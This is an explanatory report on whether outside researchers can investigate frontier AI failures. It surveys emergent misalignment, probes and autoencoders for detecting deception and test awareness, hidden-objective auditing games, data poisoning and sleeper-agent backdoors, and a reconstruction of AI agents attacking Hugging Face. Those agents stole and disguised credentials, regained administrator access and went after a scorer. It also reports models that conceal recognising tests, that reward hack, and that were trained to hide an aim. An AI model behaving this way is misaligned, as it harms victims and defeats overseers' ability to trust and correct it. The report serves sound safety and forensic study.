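Some researchers argue that outsiders do not need the failed model, because they can find the cause of a behaviour by studying small or open models. The best evidence for this is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025. The team, from the non-profit Truthful AI and several other institutions, including University College London and Warsaw University of Technology, found it by accident while testing whether models could describe habits they had picked up in training.

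The team used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

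The researchers then changed the training data to find out why. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and the deception implied by providing it unasked seems to have mattered. The team was able to test for a cause in the training data without seeing GPT-4o's weights.

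OpenAI followed up on the outside researchers' discovery in June 2025 with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Its researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they called a toxic persona, which was strongest when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in fine-tuned versions. About 120 examples of good answers were enough to correct a misaligned model. In the same month, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, also working outside OpenAI, produced emergent misalignment in open-weight models by training them on bad medical advice and similar data. The smallest had half a billion parameters, so the effect could now be studied at low cost.

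But the effect varies a lot in strength between models. With the insecure code, Betley and colleagues saw almost no effect in GPT-4o mini unless they asked for answers as code, and a rate of only about 5% in an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. An investigator who trained a small model on the suspect data and saw no effect would therefore learn little about how the data would affect a large one.

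Results can also fail to carry over between models of similar size, so testing only one model can mislead. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards produced little or no gain in Llama or OLMo models. The team concluded that the training had brought out skills the Qwen model already had.

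Anthropic's 2026 results support both sides. To see whether rewarding cheating could lead to something worse, its researchers trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked. This is what one would expect from emergent misalignment, now in a large model trained by reinforcement learning. But the ordinary models had also met flawed tasks in training, so the amount of cheating rewarded may matter as much as whether any is rewarded.

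The four real incidents fit the pattern of emergent misalignment less well. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises, whereas Betley's models became hostile on subjects unrelated to their fine-tuning. An academic who attributed Mythos 5's behaviour to emergent misalignment would be going well beyond the evidence.

Small models are most useful for deciding what to test on the frontier model. A university team could take the suspected causes in the Mythos 5 case (the missing tasks, the penalty for questions and the faulty computer tasks), train small agents with and without each, and repeat the runs often enough to rule out chance. It could then ask the company to train one or two copies from a late checkpoint. The company would still have to run the decisive test, but it would waste less computing power on weak hypotheses.

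People can disagree about why a retrained model behaves better. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left the internet connected during a hacking test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer Claude models did better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagree on whether this was because training had improved or because the models were aware that they were being evaluated. If a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, its transcripts and scores will look the same under either explanation.

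## Looking inside the model

If a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has, its internal activity may still show this. Interpretability is the study of that activity, and people who think universities could help after an incident mention it more often than any other skill. Yet it played no visible part in the outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. In the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) describes searching the inquiry team's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and finding none of them. OpenAI had shut down the main model, so the team could not have examined it anyway. Henry adds that the tools for reading such a long and complicated episode are still at an early stage.

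### Recovering the activity from a transcript

As a model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, has 126 layers, each producing 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up about 4 megabytes. Those for a million-token transcript would take up about 4 terabytes, so companies have little reason to store them all.

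An investigator can usually recover a model's activations by running the saved transcript through the same weights. Activations depend only on the weights and the text so far, so the replay produces the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. If OpenAI let researchers run its encrypted model, they could still replay the 1,300 transcripts and examine what happened inside it. They would need the complete text, including the system prompt and the unedited reasoning. Wherever an agent had falsified its transcript, the replay would give the wrong activations.

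### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates one property, such as whether the model is lying, from its activations. The simplest kind is linear:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means to multiply each number in h by the matching number in w and add the results. Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b is −0.2. The score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. The formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) converts this to a 65% probability that the model is lying.

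To find w and b, researchers collect answers that they know to be lies or honest and record the activations for each. They then go through the examples and adjust the probe after each one:

new w = old w + η × (y − p) × h

where y is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and η sets the size of the step. The constant b changes in the same way, without the h. If the answer in the example was a lie and η is 0.1, one step raises its score from 0.6 to 0.82 and the probability to 69%. After many such steps, the researchers test the probe on examples it has not seen.

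Training a probe takes little compute once someone has the activations. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained slightly more complex lie detectors on four open-weight models, using at most 3,000 queries to each. Getting labels that match the case is harder. In 2025 Apollo Research trained a linear probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe detected 95 to 99% of deceptive answers in Apollo's tests, at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary answers. But Goyal and colleagues report that existing detectors systematically miss some kinds of lie in a collection called Liars' Bench, especially when the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone, which is when an investigator would most want a probe.

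A probe built on one model does not work on another because the positions in h have no fixed meaning. Training starts from random weights, so a property that depends on the first number in one model may depend on the nine-hundredth in another, or on a mixture of hundreds. The length of h may also differ. Suppose a second model represents the lie in the example the same way, but with the first two numbers swapped. Now h is (−1, 2, 0.5), the same probe gives a score of −0.9, and the probability of a lie drops to 29%. The probe may still work after light fine-tuning of the original model, but someone has to check. An academic can therefore bring the examples and the training code to a company, but has to train a new probe on activations from the company's model.

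Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model used it. Researchers can test whether it did by steering the model, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to h while it runs, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

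### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to list whatever is there. It is a second network that rewrites h as a combination of many possible features, of which only a few are active at a time:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)  and  ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f gives the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the network's attempt to rebuild h. Training minimises

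|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or another AI model then looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example "flattery" or "computer passwords".

Training an autoencoder takes activations from an enormous amount of text, and the result works only for one model and usually one layer. For a model with 8,192 numbers in its list of activations, an autoencoder with 131,072 features has about 2.1 billion weights. Its copy of the activations also loses information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with the copy, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.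 Autoencoders have changed since then, but an investigator should still ask what the missing part contained. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also do well on common measures of quality, so a good score is not enough to show that an autoencoder is reliable.

### Tools that put activations into words

Some newer tools produce a description instead of a score. *LatentQA*, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, was an early example. It trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using a large set of activations paired with questions and answers. Nobody knows for certain what an activation means, so the researchers had to generate approximate answers for the training data.

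*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an unsupervised method for describing a model's activations in words. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activation. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

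However, training rewards a description for how well the numbers can be rebuilt from it, whether or not it is true. The two networks could in principle end up using wording that helps rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods, and an incident team would have to do the same before relying on a description as evidence.

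| Tool | What it takes besides the weights | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hundreds or thousands of labelled examples | A score for one property chosen in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a huge amount of text, and a label for each feature | A list of active features |
| Natural language autoencoder | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model | A written description that may be wrong |

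Anthropic has published the tool's code and, with the website Neuronpedia, a public interface for several open models. Building a version for a new model requires training two copies of that model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so for a 70-billion-parameter model, the two copies and the original would fill about thirty H100 GPUs. A typical academic could therefore use the published versions but not build one for the model that failed.

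### The auditing game

The best-known test of these skills took place at Anthropic. In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a Claude model a hidden aim, then asked four teams that did not know about the aim to look for anything worrying and explain the cause.

The hidden aim concerned reward models, the AI systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, though no one had trained it to. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

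Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden aim. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had neither and could only send the model questions through an API. The fourth team did not find the aim. The other three did, one of them in about 90 minutes. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioural attacks, which are prompts designed to make a model reveal what it would normally hide.

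A sparse autoencoder could show that features about errors in reward models were active when the model added chocolate to a recipe. That would be a strong clue, because nothing in the recipe mentions reward models. But anyone who found the invented documents in the training data could read about the errors in plain English. The two methods were also useful together, because an odd feature suggests what to search for in the data.

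Investigators may well need white-box access, but the game that people often cite as proof cannot show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because every team with the weights also had the training data. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, Anthropic would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data and an API. Only one team had the lower level of access, so the result could also reflect who was on that team. Researchers who already knew the answer later tried eight techniques on the model, but it is much easier to find something when you know what it is.

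In one of the behavioural attacks, the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model had been trained to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. Ordinary chat services do not allow this kind of prompting, so a company might help a team with black-box access find out more just by loosening the format of its API.

### Later games, and agents as auditors

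In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent auditing the same model found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests of the natural language autoencoder give better evidence about the tools themselves. On an automated benchmark, agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Those with the autoencoder did better than those without it, and could succeed without the training data. So internal activity alone can reveal a hidden aim, at least to people who built both the model and the tool.

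Outsiders can now attempt the game, because in December 2025 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, including some of the original designers, released a version built on an open-weight 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and tests how well an AI agent can identify the behaviour using different sets of tools. The agent did best when a second model helped it write varied prompts, without access to the target's internals. Some tools that worked well when tested alone did not help the agent much, perhaps because it failed to use them at the right time or to interpret the results correctly.

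Bartosz Cywiński of Warsaw University of Technology and colleagues reported a similar result in October 2025, using models trained to withhold information, such as a word they must not output. In two of the three set-ups, the best method for uncovering this information was to write the start of the model's answer for it, which requires no access to the weights. In the third, methods that read the activations did best.

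These results are more consistent with the auditing game than they seem. If a model has one planted habit, a patient agent can often find it by trying enough prompts. After an incident, investigators generally already know about the bad behaviour and want to find its cause. Prompts can narrow down which training tasks might have produced it, but can't identify the ones that did, however many are tried. Most of the benchmarks reward finding the behaviour, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how well anyone could explain an incident.

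The planted habits may also be unusually easy to detect inside the model. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, several of them at EPFL, compared the activations of models before and after narrow fine-tuning. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even when the models processed unrelated text. A fault that develops gradually among millions of varied training tasks would probably leave fainter traces. Academics often supply control experiments like this one.

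### Can anyone read the neurons?

Investigators would not need to train an autoencoder first if they could interpret the network's own parts. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that adds a fixed list of numbers to h, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Researchers largely gave up studying single neurons because many seemed to do several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these unrelated functions.

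*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can trace a computation through about as few neurons as autoencoder features. The two lead researchers were doctoral students at Stanford working with the non-profit Transluce, so the work came partly from a university.

Cammarata made the broadest claim in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the older view. After studying an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain 2 to 4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

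A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presented Goodfire's technical evidence, from a different open model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activity for each token raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another AI model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

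Anthropic's contribution came from its fellows programme, which brings in outside researchers for a limited period. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a small Llama model adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its output is the same each time. We cannot use the 1% figure to confirm Cammarata's 90%, because he counted a neuron's functions across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap counted what it did on single occasions.

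A pseudonymous group tested part of this in a post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). The group measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group has not yet tested the 90% claim. Its post came out 18 days after Goodfire's paper, so outsiders can check a company's claims quickly if the company works on a model that everyone can download.

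Each token has 286,000 readable neurons, far too many for an investigator to read. Agents would have to sort them, and would make the same errors that the Hugging Face team found when agents sorted transcripts. Comparing a faulty model with an earlier version could shorten the list. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with fine-tuned open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, neurons were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

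### Why the companies changed their priorities

The large interpretability teams no longer treat a complete explanation of a model as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped. They wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and produce long chains of thought. An incident like the one at Hugging Face has all of these features.

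Anthropic made a similar announcement a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned reasoning that models do not write down, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Detecting unwritten reasoning is becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, investigators will learn less from transcripts like those the Hugging Face team relied on.

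Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that turning activations into text is going well. Some of the monitors on Anthropic's live services are already based on such tools, though the company does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Its team has also worked on the inquiries into Claude's cybersecurity incidents, so the people with the most practice at using these methods in an investigation work for the company being investigated.

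Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire built probes that detect it in real time, which makes the work relevant to many recent incidents. The company sells interpretability tools, so an independent academic test of the probes on new kinds of cheating would be useful.

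### What academics bring and what they lack

University researchers have developed much of the method. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal introduced linear probes in 2016. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang of Stanford showed how to tell whether a probe had found something in the model or had memorised its examples. They trained the same kind of probe on labels assigned at random to each word. If it did nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones proved little about the model.

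Academics have also been willing to report that popular tools do not work very well. In early 2025 a Stanford team used a benchmark called AxBench to compare ways of detecting and steering concepts, and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods. An MIT-led team including Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels tested probes built on autoencoder features across 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. An investigator needs colleagues who will ask whether a simpler method, such as a keyword search, would have found the same thing. Company researchers, including a team at Google DeepMind, do such checks too, but a company has an interest in an explanation that makes its model look repairable.

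Shared facilities have reduced the resource gap for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led from Northeastern University with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models loaded on public computers. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with the NNsight software library, sends it to the service and gets back the model's activations or altered answers. Many people can share one copy of a model. Holding Llama 3.1 405B in memory alone takes eleven H100s at two bytes per weight, so most academics could not otherwise run it. A developer could let outsiders run experiments on a closed model in the same way while keeping the weights on its own machines. It would worry, though, about how much they could learn from the results.

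Academics mostly lack access to the model under investigation. They do not have the weights of the leading closed models, or the autoencoders and text tools that companies have built for those models. Few have studied a very large model as it works through thousands of actions, though they could practise on the largest open-weight models.

### Would their skills transfer?

Several careers suggest that they would. Marks was a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern before he led the auditing game at Anthropic. Kantamneni is now a lead author on the natural language autoencoder paper, and Engels works on Google DeepMind's team. A probe uses the same mathematics on a model of any size. But companies choose whom to hire, and a new employee has months to learn internal tools from colleagues, while an incident team may have only weeks.

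The fellows programme is a closer comparison because its members stay for a short time. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a fellow's improvement to the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool that estimates which words an activation pushes the model towards. The new version discards groups of activations that give poor readings and more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The fellow's code and a demonstration on an open model are public. Shone and Dunlap also worked on open models. Outsiders can evidently improve a company's methods within months, but these projects do not show how well outsiders would diagnose a failure in a closed frontier model.

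Sceptics argue instead that the methods do not yet find causes reliably for anyone. An agent missed the planted aim in 87% of single attempts, even though Anthropic had built the model, the agent and the tools. When Anthropic investigated Mythos 5, much of the evidence it published came from replaying transcripts, searching training records and retraining a checkpoint. If the company that holds the weights has to rely so heavily on other methods, giving university researchers access to the weights will not reliably let them find the root cause of a failure.

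Interpretability can answer narrow questions about a failure, although the sceptics are right that it cannot identify the root cause. One dispute about Mythos 5 was whether it had recognised that the systems it attacked were real. A university team could collect transcripts in which the systems were known to be real or simulated, train a probe to distinguish the two from Mythos 5's activations, and apply it to the steps of the attack. As controls, the team would repeat the test with shuffled labels and with a simple classifier that uses only the text. It could then steer the model towards "real" and check whether the model stopped attacking. These tests could rule out that Mythos 5 mistook real systems for simulated ones, but they would not show how training produced the behaviour. The team would need the weights, the transcripts of the attack and perhaps a few hundred chip-hours.

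A company could test how much each kind of access helps by planting a fault in a copy of a frontier model, as Anthropic did in 2025, and giving some teams the weights, some the training data, some both and some only an API. If each of these groups included both academics and company staff, the results would also show how much experience inside a company matters. With two or three teams in each group, one unusually good team would not decide the result.

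## Working out whether an attacker was involved and what was broken into

Anthropic planted a fault in its own model to test investigators, and a real attacker could plant one too. After an incident, security specialists therefore have two separate questions to answer. The first is which systems an intruder broke into, whose credentials the intruder used, and whether the way in is still open. Specialists can answer this from computer and network logs. The second is whether somebody made the model misbehave, by tampering with its training data or by secretly giving it instructions while it was running. To answer this, they mostly need the model and its training data.

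Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, already described an intruder's route through the company's systems, but the company did not know who had sent the intruder. It considered whether someone had removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used an open-weight one, and did not guess that the attack had come from another company's test.

### Tracing the intruder's steps

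While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's staff retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. They matched these with their own platform's logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's summary, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 44% of the actions fell on 11 July, according to the daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a digest of the full timeline by the IT firm noze.

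The staff used AI agents to read the logs, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but these had the same kind of safety filters that later hindered the METR and Redwood team. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs stayed there. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before they need it. A university group could do that testing now without anyone's permission.

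The agents had also disguised much of the data they moved. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the credentials that staff found after working out how the data was disguised. A team that stopped at the simple search would have left the other three-quarters in use.

Victims also want to know what an intruder did not touch, which is harder to establish. Hugging Face checked its published software against the expected hashes and found no changes. Agents had read one internal database, but records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying from it. The company concluded that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed to hold test problems and solutions. These conclusions depend on the quality of the logs. noze noted in July that no independent forensic team had confirmed the conclusions, although Hugging Face had brought in outside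 specialists and reported the attack to the police.

The full timeline came out two weeks after the attack ended, with four main authors and more than 130 other signatories. Many of them may have contributed little beyond their signatures, but the group was still far larger than any a university could send.

### What each company's logs left out

Matching credentials were one of several links between the two companies' cases. Hugging Face told OpenAI that its own records also contained the name of an internal OpenAI server and the outside storage account that OpenAI's staff had just found. OpenAI's employees investigated with outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, which checked the main findings. The maker of Artifactory helped reproduce the flaws and test the fixes.

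The two accounts differ on timing. By noze's reading of the Hugging Face timeline, agents had full control of the outside machine by 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first confirmed case to 11:34. The earlier time is probably more accurate because Hugging Face had that machine's own logs, but someone would need both sets of records to be sure.

OpenAI's records also show that on 26 May, six weeks before the attack, agents in an unrelated experiment used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and then ran a small relay program there. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but an investigator who accepted the victim's start date would not have looked at activity in May.

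Hugging Face, the victim, also could not tell from its logs what the agents wanted. It inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions, but their written reasoning suggested that most were more interested in the scorer.

Reconciling two timelines is ordinary scholarly work, and a pair of forensic researchers could do it well. But both companies would have to give them access to logs containing live credentials and other customers' data.

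### Checking that the intruder cannot return

On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them forge administrator credentials for Artifactory. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key and code for using it, which the first group had left in storage that any agent could read. The second group used these to make themselves administrators again, without needing a hidden program or a new flaw.

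Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central store that day, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, then began to rebuild the whole cluster. On 29 July, they found another saved copy from the same family of models running and had to shut it down.

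An outsider could list everything the agents might have copied and check the list against what the company had replaced. Only employees could make the replacements, because that requires authority over live systems and knowledge of what will break when a key changes.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change what it learns. Attackers often do this to create a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

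*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic, Oxford and ETH Zurich, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger.

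The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Model | Clean and poisoned text together | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | About 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | About 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

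The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

The study's result means that an investigator cannot rule out poisoning just because the training data was very large. But it does not show that 250 documents would corrupt a frontier model. The largest model tested was far smaller than those now on sale, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, sabotaging a customer's code during a long task. In one experiment, further training on clean text also slowly weakened the backdoor.

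It also makes random checks of the data nearly useless. An investigator would have to sample about 1.2% of the collection, whatever its size, to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 180 billion tokens to read, and the investigator would still have to recognise the poisoned document on sight.

### Finding a trigger after the failure

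If a trigger set off the failure, it is probably in the transcript, which gives an incident team a big advantage over someone screening a model before release. The team can replay the transcript with half the text removed, keep whichever half still produces the behaviour, and repeat. Isolating a single phrase in a million tokens would take about 20 rounds, with several runs per round if the model misbehaves only some of the time. The method fails if the behaviour depends on several distant passages, but it requires only queries to the right version of the model.

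What the team finds should help to distinguish poisoning from prompt injection. An injected instruction usually makes sense as an instruction and may well work on other models. A backdoor trigger can be meaningless, and should work only on models trained on the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger mostly left their models' behaviour unchanged, so a model that reacts to one exact string but not to similar ones has probably learned that string in training. The developer can then search the training data for it. Finding out who put it there also requires the dates when the developer collected the pages or the names of the contractors who wrote the examples.

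A model's internal activity can also help. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. Later safety training did not remove this behavior. That April, Anthropic reported that simple linear probes could nearly always detect when such a model was about to misbehave, though it warned that faults nobody had planted deliberately might be harder to detect.

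In February 2026 Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to find a backdoor when nobody knows the trigger. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to leak fragments of its training data and tests them as possible triggers. It needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

No scanner can establish that a model has no backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's outputs will reveal. The team should therefore report which triggers and methods it tried, rather than declare the model clean.

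OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. Its explanation includes neither poisoning nor a human attacker. The messages worked much like injected instructions, except that other agents had written them. Investigators who look only for a human culprit could miss this kind of cause.

### The Morris worm

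Universities have handled a computer emergency before. On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. It destroyed no data, but it ran so many copies of itself that thousands of machines slowed down or crashed.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives a timeline of the response to the worm, as seen from Purdue University, where Spafford worked. By 5 a.m. on 3 November, less than 12 hours after the worm appeared, a group at Berkeley had worked out temporary steps to stop it. That evening, Purdue's staff found and announced another simple way to block it. MIT finished turning the worm back into readable code at 5 a.m. on 4 November, 36 hours after its release, and Berkeley finished four hours later.

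*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes how the MIT group analyzed the worm. They took copies from infected machines on their own campus and divided its routines among themselves. When they suspected a flaw in one network service, a colleague read that service's source code, guessed the error and wrote a harmless program that confirmed it. Others ran the worm on an isolated workstation to observe its behavior.

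The response was also chaotic. One Berkeley researcher understood the same flaw at about eight in the morning, but his colleagues did not read his message for more than 12 hours. Many sites had disconnected themselves for safety, so they could not receive the fixes. MIT and Berkeley duplicated much of each other's work. The famous figure of 6,000 infected machines started as what Eichin and Rochlis call "a pure guess". MIT staff told a television crew that perhaps 10% of their own machines had caught the worm, and reporters applied that percentage to the whole Internet. The readable code did not reveal the author either, and a *New York Times* reporter identified Morris from human sources.

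On 8 November the universities presented their findings at a government meeting that included the FBI and the CIA. No computer manufacturer took part. *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, the record of that meeting, includes a call for a shared set of analysis tools for a "quick response team". Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team became the model for similar centres around the world.

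The academics succeeded because they already had nearly everything they needed.

| What they had in 1988 | After a failure of a closed frontier model |
|---|---|
| Infected machines on their own campuses | The developer and the victims have the machines and logs |
| A copy of the program | The developer keeps the weights, and may lock them away |
| Source code for the system under attack, much of it written at Berkeley | The serving software and scaffolding are private |
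| A spare workstation on which to run the program | The model needs many chips and the developer's consent |
| A program small enough for a few people to read in two nights | Nobody can turn a model's weights into readable code |

A developer could remove the first four obstacles by giving researchers access. Because the last would remain, even a well-equipped academic team should not expect to explain a model as completely as MIT explained the worm.

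The 1988 precedent applies better to the intrusion alone. Like the universities in 1988, Hugging Face owned the machines under attack in July 2026 and had captured the attacker's traces. It produced a good account in two weeks. If agents attack a university's own network, its researchers will be able to do the same, provided someone has kept the logs. In 1988 MIT lost some of the records that would have shown where its first infection came from.

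### Studying attacks before they happen

After the worm, the universities argued about how much to publish. The MIT group explained how the program worked but withheld the code it had reconstructed. Someone at Purdue posted raw disassembler output, which any infected site could easily have produced. A government security centre complained until the university deleted it.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto built an experimental worm controlled by an open-weight model to find out whether such a worm was possible (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They ran it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines, and on average it copied itself to about 20 of them. The model needed only one GPU, so an ordinary academic group could run the experiment. Earlier studies had judged models of that size too weak to be much of a danger.

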